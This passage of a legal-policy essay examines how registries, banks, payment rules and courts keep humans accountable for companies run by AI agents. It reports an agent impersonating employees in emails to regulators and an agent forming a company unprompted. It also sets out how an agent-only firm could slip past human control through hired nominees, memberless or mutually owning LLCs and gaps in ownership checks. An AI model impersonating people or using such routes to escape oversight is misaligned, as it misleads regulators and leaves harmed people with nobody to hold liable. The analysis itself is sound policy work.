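# Payment systems and legal liability as human control over companies run by AI agents

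## Companies run by AI agents and where humans still have a hold on them

An agent-only firm is a company in which AI agents make all the management decisions and do all or nearly all of the work, regardless of who legally owns it. An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals and takes actions, such as answering email, ordering stock, setting prices and sending payments, without a human approving each step. An agent-only firm would still have to deal with company registries, banks, payment networks and courts. These institutions developed to deal with companies staffed by people, and many of their rules rely on a person to sign, answer or pay. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that Delaware is considering a draft law under which AI agents could manage companies, so it is becoming a practical question whether such rules can keep a human accountable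 for a company where no humans work.

Many companies use AI without coming near this definition. A retailer may let software forecast its sales while a human manager decides what to order. *Superintelligence and Law*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), sketches a startup that comes closer. Its founder gives market research, a product prototype and an investor pitch to three agents, which then work without human oversight. The founder still reads their work and decides what to do next, so a human manages the firm. If agents took over those tasks too, it would be an agent-only firm, even if the founder kept the shares.

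### Andon Market

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, comes fairly close to being a company run by an AI agent. It opened on 1 April 2026 under the direction of an agent called Luna, according to the media company Pirate Wires. The startup Andon Labs set up the shop as an experiment. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a profile on the startup investor's website, gives the company's aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and then left Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it", according to the launch post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. The founders also put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit.

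Luna described its work in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's blog published about two weeks after the shop opened. It lists supplier outreach, pricing, stock orders, staff schedules, the website and social media among its daily decisions, and says it makes most of them without human input. That week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, consignment deals with artists and changes to the staff's hours. It has access to the bank account, purchasing and sales data, email, Slack and a phone system. It turned to "the Board", apparently its human overseers at Andon Labs, when a checkout tool broke, and it also asks the Board for new capabilities. A reader had asked for logs that would separate human decisions from Luna's. Luna responded with a description instead, which is weaker evidence because it is a language model's account of its own conduct.

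People do the physical work in the shop. Luna advertised the jobs and interviewed the applicants by phone, and the staff now take its instructions over Slack. An Axios reporter saw them greet customers and restock the shelves (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). The staff also correct Luna. It once decided to leave the shop without its planned staff over a busy weekend, but reversed this after talking to the team, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

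Andon Labs formally employs the staff of Andon Market and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported, although the shop's home page advertises an "AI-owned boutique" and quotes "Luna, Owner". People also had to sign the shop's lease, as Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told USA Today in an interview quoted by the personal-finance site Moneywise.

In August 2026 Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a written warning, but the handbook dropped out of its memory, and for weeks Luna excused the lateness. Andon Labs admitted that "we had to remind her to act" in a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). A human had noticed the problem and prompted Luna. If the worker had wanted to contest the dismissal, the employer to pursue was Andon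 Labs. Andon Market is therefore not an agent-only firm, because humans do the physical work and sometimes have to prompt Luna. The shop was still losing money in September, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a report for the German technology site ComputerBase.

### Legal persons, owners and payments

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI agents are not. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the decentralised autonomous organisation, a body whose members govern it through blockchain software, as the nearest exception. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise such organisations as legal entities, but both require a human to take part and someone to register the organisation. In practice, an agent that manages a company gets around its own lack of legal personhood,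 because the company owns the stock and owes the rent even though the agent chose both.

An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. Luna's principal is Andon Labs. Lawyers traditionally use "agent" only for a person who acts for a principal, so by that definition Luna is a tool of Andon Labs, like a cash register.

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe its debts. If someone puts $10,000 into a company and the company ends up owing $500,000, the owner loses the $10,000 and the creditors share whatever the company has left. A court can set this rule aside and make the owners pay, which lawyers call veil piercing, but it needs a reason, such as an owner treating the company's money as their own. Suing a company is usually pointless if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few reachable assets to pay what a court may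 award.

Companies pay each other over payment rails such as card networks, bank transfers and, more recently, stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. Before a bank lets a company use its rails, it must carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish the company's identity and find its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, directly or through other companies. The checks exist partly because people hide behind nominees, who lend their names as owners or directors while someone else makes the decisions.

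### From registration to dissolution

Suppose an agent-only firm sells electric heaters online in the United States. Someone has to register it with a state by signing the formation document and giving an address where a representative will accept legal papers. To get a tax number, the firm then has to give the federal tax authority the name of an individual responsible for it.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace this kind of registration back to the surnames that the Qin dynasty imposed on its subjects to tax and conscript them. Today a firm must register before it can sue or be sued in a state's courts, and few suppliers would sign a contract that nobody could enforce. AI agents have no comparable identity system. A registry can record the heater firm, but the record need not show which agent runs it.

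The firm next applies for a bank account. The bank asks for more information than the registry does, including which humans own and control the firm, and it can refuse the account if the answers are unsatisfactory.

Once it has an account, the firm can start making contracts. A warehouse landlord or a heater factory will want to know that whoever agrees to the terms has authority to bind the company. Luna's orders of greeting cards suggest that many small suppliers never ask, but Andon Labs had to sign the three-year lease.

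To take card payments, the firm also needs a payment processor, a business that connects shops to the card networks. The processor may have to refund customers if the firm disappears, so it has its own reasons to find out who is behind the firm and whom to contact when there are many disputes.

If a heater from a company run by an AI agent catches fire and burns down a customer's kitchen, a product-safety regulator will ask who approved the wiring and expect a person to answer. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that an agent Andon Labs put in charge of a Stockholm café impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators within its first two weeks. A regulator can evidently receive an answer in an employee's name that the employee did not write.

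When the customer sues, the papers go to the address on the register. In most American courts, a company can appear only through a licensed lawyer, who is human. The court can order witnesses to testify under oath, but an agent-only firm may have nobody to call. The firm may also have claims of its own, for instance against the factory. Kolt points out that agents have no standing to bring such claims and suggests that they recruit human helpers. Platforms such as Rent-A-Human already let AI agents hire people.

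The last step is dissolution. Normally the owners or managers file to close the company, pay its creditors and divide what remains. If nobody files, the state may strike the company off for unpaid fees, or a court may appoint a person to sell the assets. Dissolution ends the company as a legal person but doesn't stop the software, which can go on sending emails and spending any money it can still reach until someone cuts off its server or accounts.

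### The last human control

Much of the control over an ordinary firm's conduct comes from the people who work there. A bookkeeper can refuse to enter a false invoice, and an engineer who thinks the wiring is unsafe can warn the regulator. A firm run only by AI agents has no such employees, so the demands that registries, banks, payment processors and courts make from outside may be the last human control over it. If those demands also weaken, the firm becomes a small instance of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over institutions that no longer depend on their work.

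*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) makes a reasonable case that traceable firms without managers are unlikely to upset existing patterns of accountability, because the legal persons who own a company still have ultimate authority over it. If the owner is another company, the humans who manage that company provide an indirect human link. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly says that current law traces every action of an AI system to a legal person, and that every legal person is ultimately tied to humans.

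The argument holds for Andon Market. It is weaker when the parent company is also an agent-only firm, because the search for a human must then go up another level, and the shareholder at the top may not know what the company at the bottom sells. Finding that shareholder also does not settle who is liable. Hadfield and Koh consider a rule that would register every contracting agent to a human or company liable for everything the agent does. They see two legal obstacles. Few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor avoid, and a principal is normally liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. When the whole instruction is "go make $1 million", it is hard to say what the principal foresaw or what the agent had authority to do.

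Accountability therefore needs more than a name at the end of a chain. It is meaningful if one and the same human meets five tests:

1. The person is identifiable. Outsiders can find out who they are, and the name belongs to someone real.
2. The person is within reach of a court, because they live or keep property where its orders take effect.
3. The person has something to lose, such as savings, a professional licence or their liberty.
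4. The person knows enough about the company to notice that something is wrong and to answer questions about it.
5. The person can stop the company. They can halt the agents or cut off their money, and they know how.

The founders of Andon Labs probably pass all five. Their names are public, and their company is based in San Francisco and has to pay three years of rent and its employees' wages. They knew about the late employee before Luna acted. Luna depends on them for working tools, so they could presumably shut it down.

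The heater firm's sole owner and director could be a retired dock worker who took $300 to lend his name. The agent might have found him on a platform where people hire themselves out. His passport is genuine and his name is on the file, so he passes the first test. But he lives in a country whose courts do not enforce American judgments, and he has no savings to seize. He has never seen the accounts and does not know that the firm sells heaters. As director, he would have the legal power to tell the bank to freeze the firm's money, but he does not know which bank the firm uses.

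## Whether company law already allows a company with no human in it

The heater firm's agent would not need to pay the dock worker for his name if a company could exist with no owner or director. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014, including in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), that American law already allows this. He relies on the limited liability company (LLC), which leaves most of its internal rules to its founders. An LLC's owners, called members, set out these rules in an operating agreement, a private contract that they generally do not have to file with the state.

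### A company that follows software

An operating agreement can tie a company's decisions to almost anything that someone can prove in court. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern gives the example of owners whose pay depends on a formula that software calculates and no human understands in detail. The result still binds the owners because they agreed to use the formula. He applies the same reasoning to every decision a company makes. If the heater firm's agreement provides that the firm buys whatever stock its AI agent orders, the agent's order is the firm's order, whether or not the agent is a legal person.

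This alone does not remove the humans, because members can normally amend the agreement and take back control. Bayern therefore proposes four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does what a software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and any rights in the software to the LLC.
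4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.

The LLC would remain a legal person, but nobody inside it could overrule the software. Bayern suggests that the founder hire a lawyer on retainer before leaving, because a company that does not respond to a lawsuit can lose by default.

The plan depends on what the state's LLC statute does when the last member leaves:

- The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law on which more than twenty states base their statutes, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change or remove, and the official comment on the section supports him.
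- New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides.
- Delaware allows 90 days, or another period set in the agreement, for a new member to take the last one's place.
- Virginia has no default time limit for finding a new member, and an LLC there can start without any.
- Minnesota has the 90-day rule, but the clock starts only once a first member has joined.

Bayern is probably right that an agreement can lengthen these periods, but it is less clear that it can make them endless. New York and Delaware give the extra time so that somebody can replace the last member, and a judge could reasonably refuse to read "such other period" as "forever". In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki called Bayern's reading of the New York statute and the uniform act "questionable". Even if a court agreed with LoPucki, the company would not vanish at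 once, because a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone sells its assets and pays its debts. This can take years, and Bayern argues that software could direct that work too.

German lawyers have debated companies without members since 1915. Most now accept that a German limited company can exist without members, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves, according to *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* by Bayern, Burri and colleagues. One argument against a permanently memberless company is that it has no functioning body to make decisions. Bayern, Burri and colleagues argue that this objection is much weaker if software can make those decisions.

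### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's other route avoids the question of whether an LLC needs members. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that requires it to follow the software. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, and neither has a human member. LoPucki thinks this route probably works under the LLC statutes of all or nearly all states. Delaware's draft law on AI-managed companies would block this route for the companies it covers by forbidding any of them to own another.

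A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers who are each paid a small fee to become members of an LLC. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and 20 have taken a second fee to always vote no, so no change can pass. Outsiders could in principle identify every member, but none of the members could stop the company. Bayern adds that a founder willing to lie could name a false member.

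### Whether a court would refuse

Bayern wrote his 2019 essay mainly to answer Matthew Scherer, who had argued in the *Nevada Law Journal* that courts would not accept an LLC without members. Bayern has the stronger argument on two points about New York's LLC statute. Scherer argued that because the statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", an LLC that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern replied that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute lets an LLC go without members for a time. Scherer also argued that the statute's use of "him or her" for a manager suggests the legislature wanted humans in charge, but companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

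Bayern is less convincing when he takes shelf companies as proof that the law already tolerates memberless companies. Shelf companies are LLCs that people form without members and keep until someone needs one. He concedes that they differ from a company that software runs. A shelf company does no business and is meant to have an owner eventually, so a legislature that allows it has not necessarily agreed to a trading company that nobody will ever own.

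Scherer's broader objection was that the result is absurd and that courts avoid absurd readings of statutes. Bayern asks how the question would ever reach a judge. In his example, an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out about the robot and sue. It is hard to say what wrong they have suffered. If the court undid the sale, it would have to decide whether the seller gets the house back and also keeps the money.

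The example works because nobody has been hurt. If the heater firm could not pay the customer whose kitchen burned down, the customer would have good reason to ask the court to disregard the arrangement and make the founder pay. A judge might then read the operating agreement less generously.

A human usually signs the formation document, but requiring a signature would not keep a human in the company, because the founder can withdraw a week later and never learn what the company sells. Under the uniform act, the document contains little more than the company's name, its address and the representative who accepts legal papers. The founder may also be hard to punish. LoPucki argues that if a founder gave the software a general goal such as making money and it later arranged a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended the crime. They might have to settle for a lesser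 charge of recklessness.

Bayern's essay relies on the wording of statutes and cites no ruling on an LLC run by software. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that an AI system cannot be an author under American copyright law. Liebman adds in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that no court has recognised an AI system as a legal person. Neither point settles the dispute, because in Bayern's scheme the legal person is the LLC, and its operating agreement only refers to the software.

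### Corporations and human directors

It is harder to remove every human from a corporation than from an LLC. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. Delaware's LLC statute has no such rule, and another company can be an LLC's member or manager. Bayern concluded from rules like section 141(b) that a corporation could not be autonomous.

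LoPucki disagreed, reading the board as optional because Section 141(a) puts a board of directors in charge of a corporation unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate gives it no board and has BA 230 LLC manage it. Delaware registered the company, which is evidence that the registry will accept such an arrangement, but a judge might still reject it if someone challenged it. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many other states follow, is clearer because it lets shareholders agree to do without a board.

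Even a rule that directors must be human may achieve little. Offshore centres have a large trade in nominee directors, who act on written instructions and resign when told to. LoPucki cites a press report on two people who were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies, which is more than anyone could keep track of. Nominees who simply obey are breaking the law, because directors must act in what they believe to be the company's interest, but LoPucki finds that the practice is common. An AI agent that controlled a company's shares could hire such a director as easily as a human owner can.

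### Why LoPucki wants to keep such companies out

LoPucki argues that a company can give software the identity it needs for ordinary business. A program can encrypt a victim's files and collect a ransom in bitcoin, but without an identity it cannot use the money to lease a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier. A false human identity can always be exposed, whereas a company is a lawful identity that business people are used to dealing with. He expects companies without humans to do best in crime and terrorism, because the police would have nobody to arrest.

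Bayern answered that software can already do nearly all of this with the help of one willing human. LoPucki replied that the human matters, because even a dishonest owner will refuse to do some things, can go to prison, and has friends and relatives who may object. Software has none of these restraints unless somebody builds them in, and it can copy itself into new companies much faster than a criminal can find reliable partners.

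LoPucki's strongest point is about prison, because the threat of it cannot deter a company that has nobody to imprison. Such a company would not necessarily ignore the law, though. LoPucki accepts that outsiders can deter software from particular methods, even if they cannot deter it from its goal, so an agent pursuing profit might still avoid conduct that leads to large fines. His forecast about crime is more speculative, since in 2018 he had no such companies to study.

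### Charter competition and the internal affairs doctrine

LoPucki thinks humans should not allow companies with no human in them, but doubts that any one state could keep them out. A company can register in a state where it has no office, staff or customers, and the state earns fees and taxes from the registration. States therefore compete to offer rules that founders like, which lawyers call charter competition. LoPucki puts Delaware's income from company fees and franchise taxes at 27 percent of its budget in 2004. If a state banned companies without humans, their founders could register elsewhere, and the state would lose some of its income from registrations. He argues that this competition pushes states towards having no meaningful regulation.

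Founders can rely on the rules they have chosen because of the internal affairs doctrine. Under it, courts apply the law of the state where a company is registered to questions about its internal organisation, such as who its members are, who manages it and how they vote. In *McDermott v. Lewis* (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a Delaware subsidiary that held shares in its Panamanian parent. The court let the subsidiary vote those shares because Panama's law allowed it in limited circumstances, even though Delaware's own statute bars a subsidiary from voting shares in its parent.

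A court in Ohio would apply Virginia law to decide whether a Virginia LLC can have no members. Bayern concludes that if even one state allowed LLCs without members, they could operate throughout the country.

He is probably right about how such companies are organised, but the doctrine covers only internal affairs. If the heater firm sells in Ohio, it has to obey Ohio's product-safety, consumer and tax laws no matter where it is registered. Ohio could probably also require the firm to have a responsible human before licensing it to sell certain goods. Charter competition would weaken such a rule less, because the firm would still need the licence to sell to Ohio customers if it registered in another state.

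### Companies governed through a blockchain

Some legislatures have deliberately given software a role in running companies. Wyoming and Tennessee let a decentralised autonomous organisation register as a type of LLC, and Utah has created a separate legal form for one. Members typically vote with digital tokens, and a smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain) carries out the result. Vermont has a similar law that lets an LLC run its governance "in whole or in part" through a blockchain, which Bayern cites as evidence that legislatures are moving towards control by software.

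These laws give him only partial support. A smart contract carries out rules that the members could read before they joined, whereas an AI agent makes a fresh judgement each time. The laws also assume that somebody takes part. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands require a human participant. Tennessee does not, but at least one member has to sign the founding document.

The Tennessee requirement may be easy to satisfy without a human member, because the state's general definition of "person" includes companies. Voting by token creates another gap, because an AI agent can hold the digital key that controls tokens even though it cannot legally own them. The blockchain software would then count the agent's vote like any other, even if the tokens legally belonged to a human who had never looked at the proposal.

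### State bans on AI personhood

Other laws appear to point in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood. Four states have enacted one:

- Idaho's law of 2022 provides that artificial intelligence, along with animals, objects and "environmental elements", "shall not be granted personhood".
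- North Dakota passed a law in 2023 that AI Frontiers counts as a ban. Liebman shows that the legislature took the ban out before the vote and left only a general definition of "person".
- Utah's law, which the Utah Legislature (2024) passed a year later, forbids government bodies to grant legal personhood to AI or recognise it. An animal-rights group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, has challenged the law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).
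- Tennessee's governor signed Senate Bill 837, which excludes AI from the definition of legal personhood, in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

Several other bills have stalled. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported that Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved House Bill 3546 by 94 votes to 2 and that a committee backed it in April. The bill apparently failed, because HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the state ended its session with almost no new AI rules. In Ohio, Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported in November that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation, which would include House Bill 469, before their December deadline.

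The Regulatory Review listed bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington as pending in June. In September, a Kentucky state representative announced a bill that would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

The enacted bans probably do not apply to an ordinary company run by software. They stop a state from treating the software as a person, but a company run only by AI agents does not need its software to have that status. When Utah registers an LLC, it gives rights to the LLC, no matter who makes the decisions under the operating agreement.

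The first draft of Idaho's bill denied personhood to "inanimate objects", which could arguably have included corporations. Liebman describes how the sponsor, to protect companies, replaced it with a version that preserves the status of every business entity that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. AI Frontiers finds that the enacted laws leave open whether something that is not a person can run a corporation.

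A court could still decide that a memberless LLC amounts to AI personhood, and the word "recognize" in Utah's law leaves some room for that interpretation. The legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations that AI operates. The argument would be harder to make against the heater firm, which has a human owner and director on file, even if he does nothing.

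The bans help somewhat with accountability because they make it harder for a company to argue that its software is the person who should pay. That argument was one of the worries behind the Oklahoma bill.

The unenacted bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office, according to AI Frontiers. If they passed, a company registered in one of these states could not appoint an agent as its chief executive, but it could give the title to a nominee and let the agent make the decisions. A company registered elsewhere might be able to keep its AI chief executive, because the choice of officers is normally one of a company's internal affairs.

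## Opening a bank account: identity checks and the search for a human owner

Even if Bayern is right that a founder can leave an LLC with no human in it, the company still needs somewhere to keep its money. American banks check new business customers under two federal regulations. The identification rule requires the bank to establish that the company exists. The ownership rule, which bankers call the customer due diligence rule, requires the bank to identify the people who own and control the company. A company with no humans can satisfy the identification rule with paperwork, so the bank relies almost entirely on the ownership rule to find a human.

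### Proof that the company exists

Suppose the heater firm applies to an American bank. The identification rule (eCFR, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*) requires the bank to obtain the company's name, a physical address such as its main place of business, and its taxpayer identification number before opening the account. A company that has applied for a tax number but not yet received one can supply it later.

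The bank must then verify these details within a reasonable time. It can check documents such as certified articles of incorporation or a business licence, contact the company, compare its details with a public database or ask other banks for references. The aim is "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. For a company, that mostly means believing that the company is really on the register, which the heater firm is. The identification rule requires the bank to look at the individuals who control the account only if these methods fail.

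If the bank cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity, it follows its own written procedures, which must cover when to refuse the account, limit its use, close it or report it to the government as suspicious.

Regulators have recently relaxed one part of the identity check. Banks still need a customer's tax number, but they may now get it from a trusted third party, such as a credit bureau, instead of from the customer, according to King & Spalding's *Fed Follows Earlier OCC, FDIC and NCUA Orders*.

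### Owners and the controlling person

The ownership rule applies to corporations, LLCs and similar entities. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* defines two kinds of beneficial owner that the bank must identify:

- each individual, "if any", who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company, which can mean up to four people
- a single individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, such as a chief executive or managing member

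Because of the words "if any", the bank need not name an owner for Bayern's memberless LLC or for his pair of LLCs that own each other. It also need not name one for a company owned by five people with 20 percent each, since they all fall below the threshold. But the bank must always identify a controlling individual, and that requirement is the main obstacle in American banking rules to a company with no human in it.

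The rule is less of an obstacle to an agent-only firm that has a human on paper. The dock worker is the heater firm's director, and a director could plausibly be said to have responsibility for the company even if he never exercises it. The rule also covers anyone else who "regularly performs similar functions", which suggests that its drafters meant people who actually manage. The AI agent manages the heater firm, but it is not an individual.

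The bank usually learns these names from a form. The person opening the account certifies that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. The bank then verifies the identity of each person named, and may use a photocopy of a passport to do so. It may rely on what the company says about who its owners are unless it knows of facts that would reasonably call this into question. The bank would therefore check that the dock worker exists and that the passport is his, but it would not have to check whether he runs the company.

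When the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued the ownership rule in 2016, it explained that companies must name their real owners, not nominees. That instruction depends on there being another human behind the nominee. If the heater firm's agent recruited the dock worker by itself, an investigator who discovered that the worker was a nominee might find nobody behind him.

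Some customers face lighter checks. The ownership rule does not cover listed companies, insurers or regulated banks, because other regulators already supervise them. A nonprofit corporation must name only its controlling person. A bank can also rely on another regulated institution's checks if that institution certifies each year that it is carrying them out.

### Checks after the account opens

The bank must check its customer against government lists of suspected terrorists, and it also screens for people and companies under sanctions. Because screening works by name, it would catch a sanctioned owner who applied openly, but not one whose software ran a company in the dock worker's name.

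Under a neighbouring section of the regulations in eCFR, banks must also continually look for suspicious transactions and, depending on the risk, keep information about a company's owners up to date. Software may make this harder. Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, points out that banks built their monitoring systems to detect abnormal human behaviour, and that an AI agent's constant automatic transfers can confuse them. He wants banks to verify who owns each agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. He writes mainly about consumers who hand their finances to an assistant. When the customer is a company run only by agents, linking an agent to the customer would identify only the company, and the bank would still need to find a person.

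Until February 2026, a bank had to identify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opened a new account. FinCEN then limited this requirement to three situations, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026): when the company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on information the bank received earlier, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it.

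FinCEN considered the change unlikely to weaken the system, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government. That is plausible for a family business whose owners rarely change, but less reassuring for Bayern's plan. A founder could open the first account as sole member, withdraw from the LLC and let the agent apply for a second account a year later. The old requirement would have made the bank ask about owners again, but now it may never ask unless something makes it suspicious.

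### What happens when no owner can be found

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards on money laundering that most countries have agreed to follow. Its Recommendation 10 tells banks how to identify a company's beneficial owners. The bank first looks for the people who ultimately hold a controlling ownership interest. If there are none, or if the bank doubts that they are in control, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means, such as a private agreement. If that search also fails, the bank identifies whoever holds the position of senior managing official.

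American banks ask for a manager in every case, whereas the FATF standard has banks look for people who control the company by means other than ownership, and treats the manager as a last resort. A human who owned no shares in the heater firm but held the only password to its agent could count as a beneficial owner under that test. An American bank could name the same person as the controlling individual, but it could name the director instead.

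The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, applies from 10 July 2027. It sets the ownership threshold for beneficial owners at 25 percent, lets the European Commission propose a lower one for riskier kinds of company, and requires banks to check separately whether anyone controls the company by other means. If a bank has exhausted every means of finding a beneficial owner, it must record that it found none, then identify all of the company's senior managing officials and verify who they are. Under the older EU directive, a bank could list a senior manager as the beneficial owner, which made a company with no known owner look like one with a known owner.

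The new record would help supervisors find agent-only firms, because they could ask a bank for every customer without a known owner. A fully autonomous company would also have no senior managing official, so the bank could not complete its checks and should refuse the account under both the FATF standard and the EU regulation. A company that honestly reports having no human should therefore not get an account in any of these systems, but one that can produce a cooperative person has a much better chance.

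*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026) proposes a stricter principle, which would treat a company's identity as only as strong as the identity of the people accountable for it and the validity of their authority to act. The heater firm's registration certificate is genuine, but under this principle it could not make up for a doubtful link to the dock worker. This is a design proposal that no bank has tried, and somebody would still have to judge whether the dock worker's authority was real.

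### The ownership register that the United States gave up

For a short time the US government also collected ownership information directly from companies. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to combat money laundering, terrorist financing and tax fraud through anonymous shell companies, as Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* explains. A shell company exists on paper but has little or no business of its own. FinCEN's rule under the act took effect in January 2024 and required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues.

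The requirement lasted barely a year for American companies. After several court fights over it, the Treasury announced on 2 March 2025 that it would not enforce the rule against American citizens or companies. On 26 March FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Bisanz and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 companies are still covered, all of them foreign and registered to do business in the country.

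FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the reports a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners" and promised that ending them would not compromise national security. FinCEN also said it would delete the information Americans had already filed.

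The exemption depends on where a company was formed. The heater firm was formed in America, so it has nothing to report even though its only owner lives abroad. A foreign company with the same owner would have to report him if it registered in the same state.

The bank checks do not replace everything investigators lost. The register also covered companies without bank accounts, including those that held all their money in stablecoins. And it was a single database. If the dock worker had lent his name to 500 companies with accounts at 60 banks, each bank would see only its own customers, while a search of the register could have found all 500.

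For companies formed from 2024, the reports also had to name the "company applicant", the individual who filed the formation papers or directed the filing. For identifying a human behind a company run by AI agents, this may be the most important requirement that was lost. Even after Bayern's founder had withdrawn, the founder's name would have stayed on file, so investigators would have known whom to ask about the software.

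The register relied on companies to report on themselves, so a company willing to mislead its bank could have sent the same false name to FinCEN. The register would have given investigators a lead, but the dock worker would still have known no more about heaters.

On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon to overturn the exemption, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They argue that FinCEN had no authority to exempt nearly every company that Congress meant to cover, and that deleting the reports already filed would break federal record-keeping rules. If FinCEN deletes the reports and the states then win, companies will have to file them again.

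Banks' ownership checks could change too. The August rule left them unchanged, and FinCEN said that collecting ownership information when an account opens remains important. But Bisanz and colleagues note that the law requires FinCEN to revise the ownership rule in light of the narrower reporting duty, and that FinCEN plans to return to this work.

### Manfred and ClawBank

In spring 2026 ClawBank, a small company that sells financial services for AI agents, claimed that its agent Manfred had gone through the whole process by itself. According to JBizNews, ClawBank announced on 1 May that Manfred had formed an Ohio company, Aineko LLC, without being directly instructed to. *Manfred Has an EIN* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) describes how Manfred also obtained a tax number, opened a federally insured deposit account in the company's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. ClawBank's developer, Justice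 Conder, calls the result a "zero-human company".

BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain infrastructure business, writes enthusiastically that no human signed the founding documents, but explains in the same article why this is hard to believe. The tax form requires a "responsible party", who must be a human with a taxpayer number and effective control of the company. The bank also needs the name of the company's human beneficial owner. Either ClawBank named Conder or another person, and Manfred filled in the paperwork for a company with a human on file, or somebody gave the authorities inaccurate information.

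ClawBank has not said publicly who the named owner was. In its statement, the company says only that it "operates within existing U.S. frameworks" and that ownership and tax rules still apply where required. *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a post on the personal blog Rentier Digital, asserts that Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor, but it cites no document or statement from him. Conder is the most likely owner because he built the system through his own company in Kent, Ohio, but the public evidence does not establish that he was the one named.

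If the word "guarantor" were accurate, Conder would have promised to pay Aineko's debts, so a creditor could sue Conder without persuading a court to pierce the corporate veil.

The order of events is also unclear. JBizNews reports that Manfred claimed in a manifesto to have a bank account before it registered the company in Ohio. If that is true, the account must have belonged to someone other than Aineko. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* more cautiously presents the whole episode as the developers' claim.

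BlockEden.xyz suggests that Aineko might also have trouble with the Corporate Transparency Act, because the company would have to report a human with substantial control. That requirement no longer applied by May 2026, because FinCEN had exempted companies formed in any state, including Ohio, more than a year earlier. Under the original rule, Aineko would have had to tell FinCEN who owned it and who directed the filing. Investigators could then have looked up this information, which ClawBank has not disclosed.

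Manfred shows that software can complete the forms, a real change from a few years ago, but not that an American bank accepted a customer with no human behind it.

### One identity check for many companies

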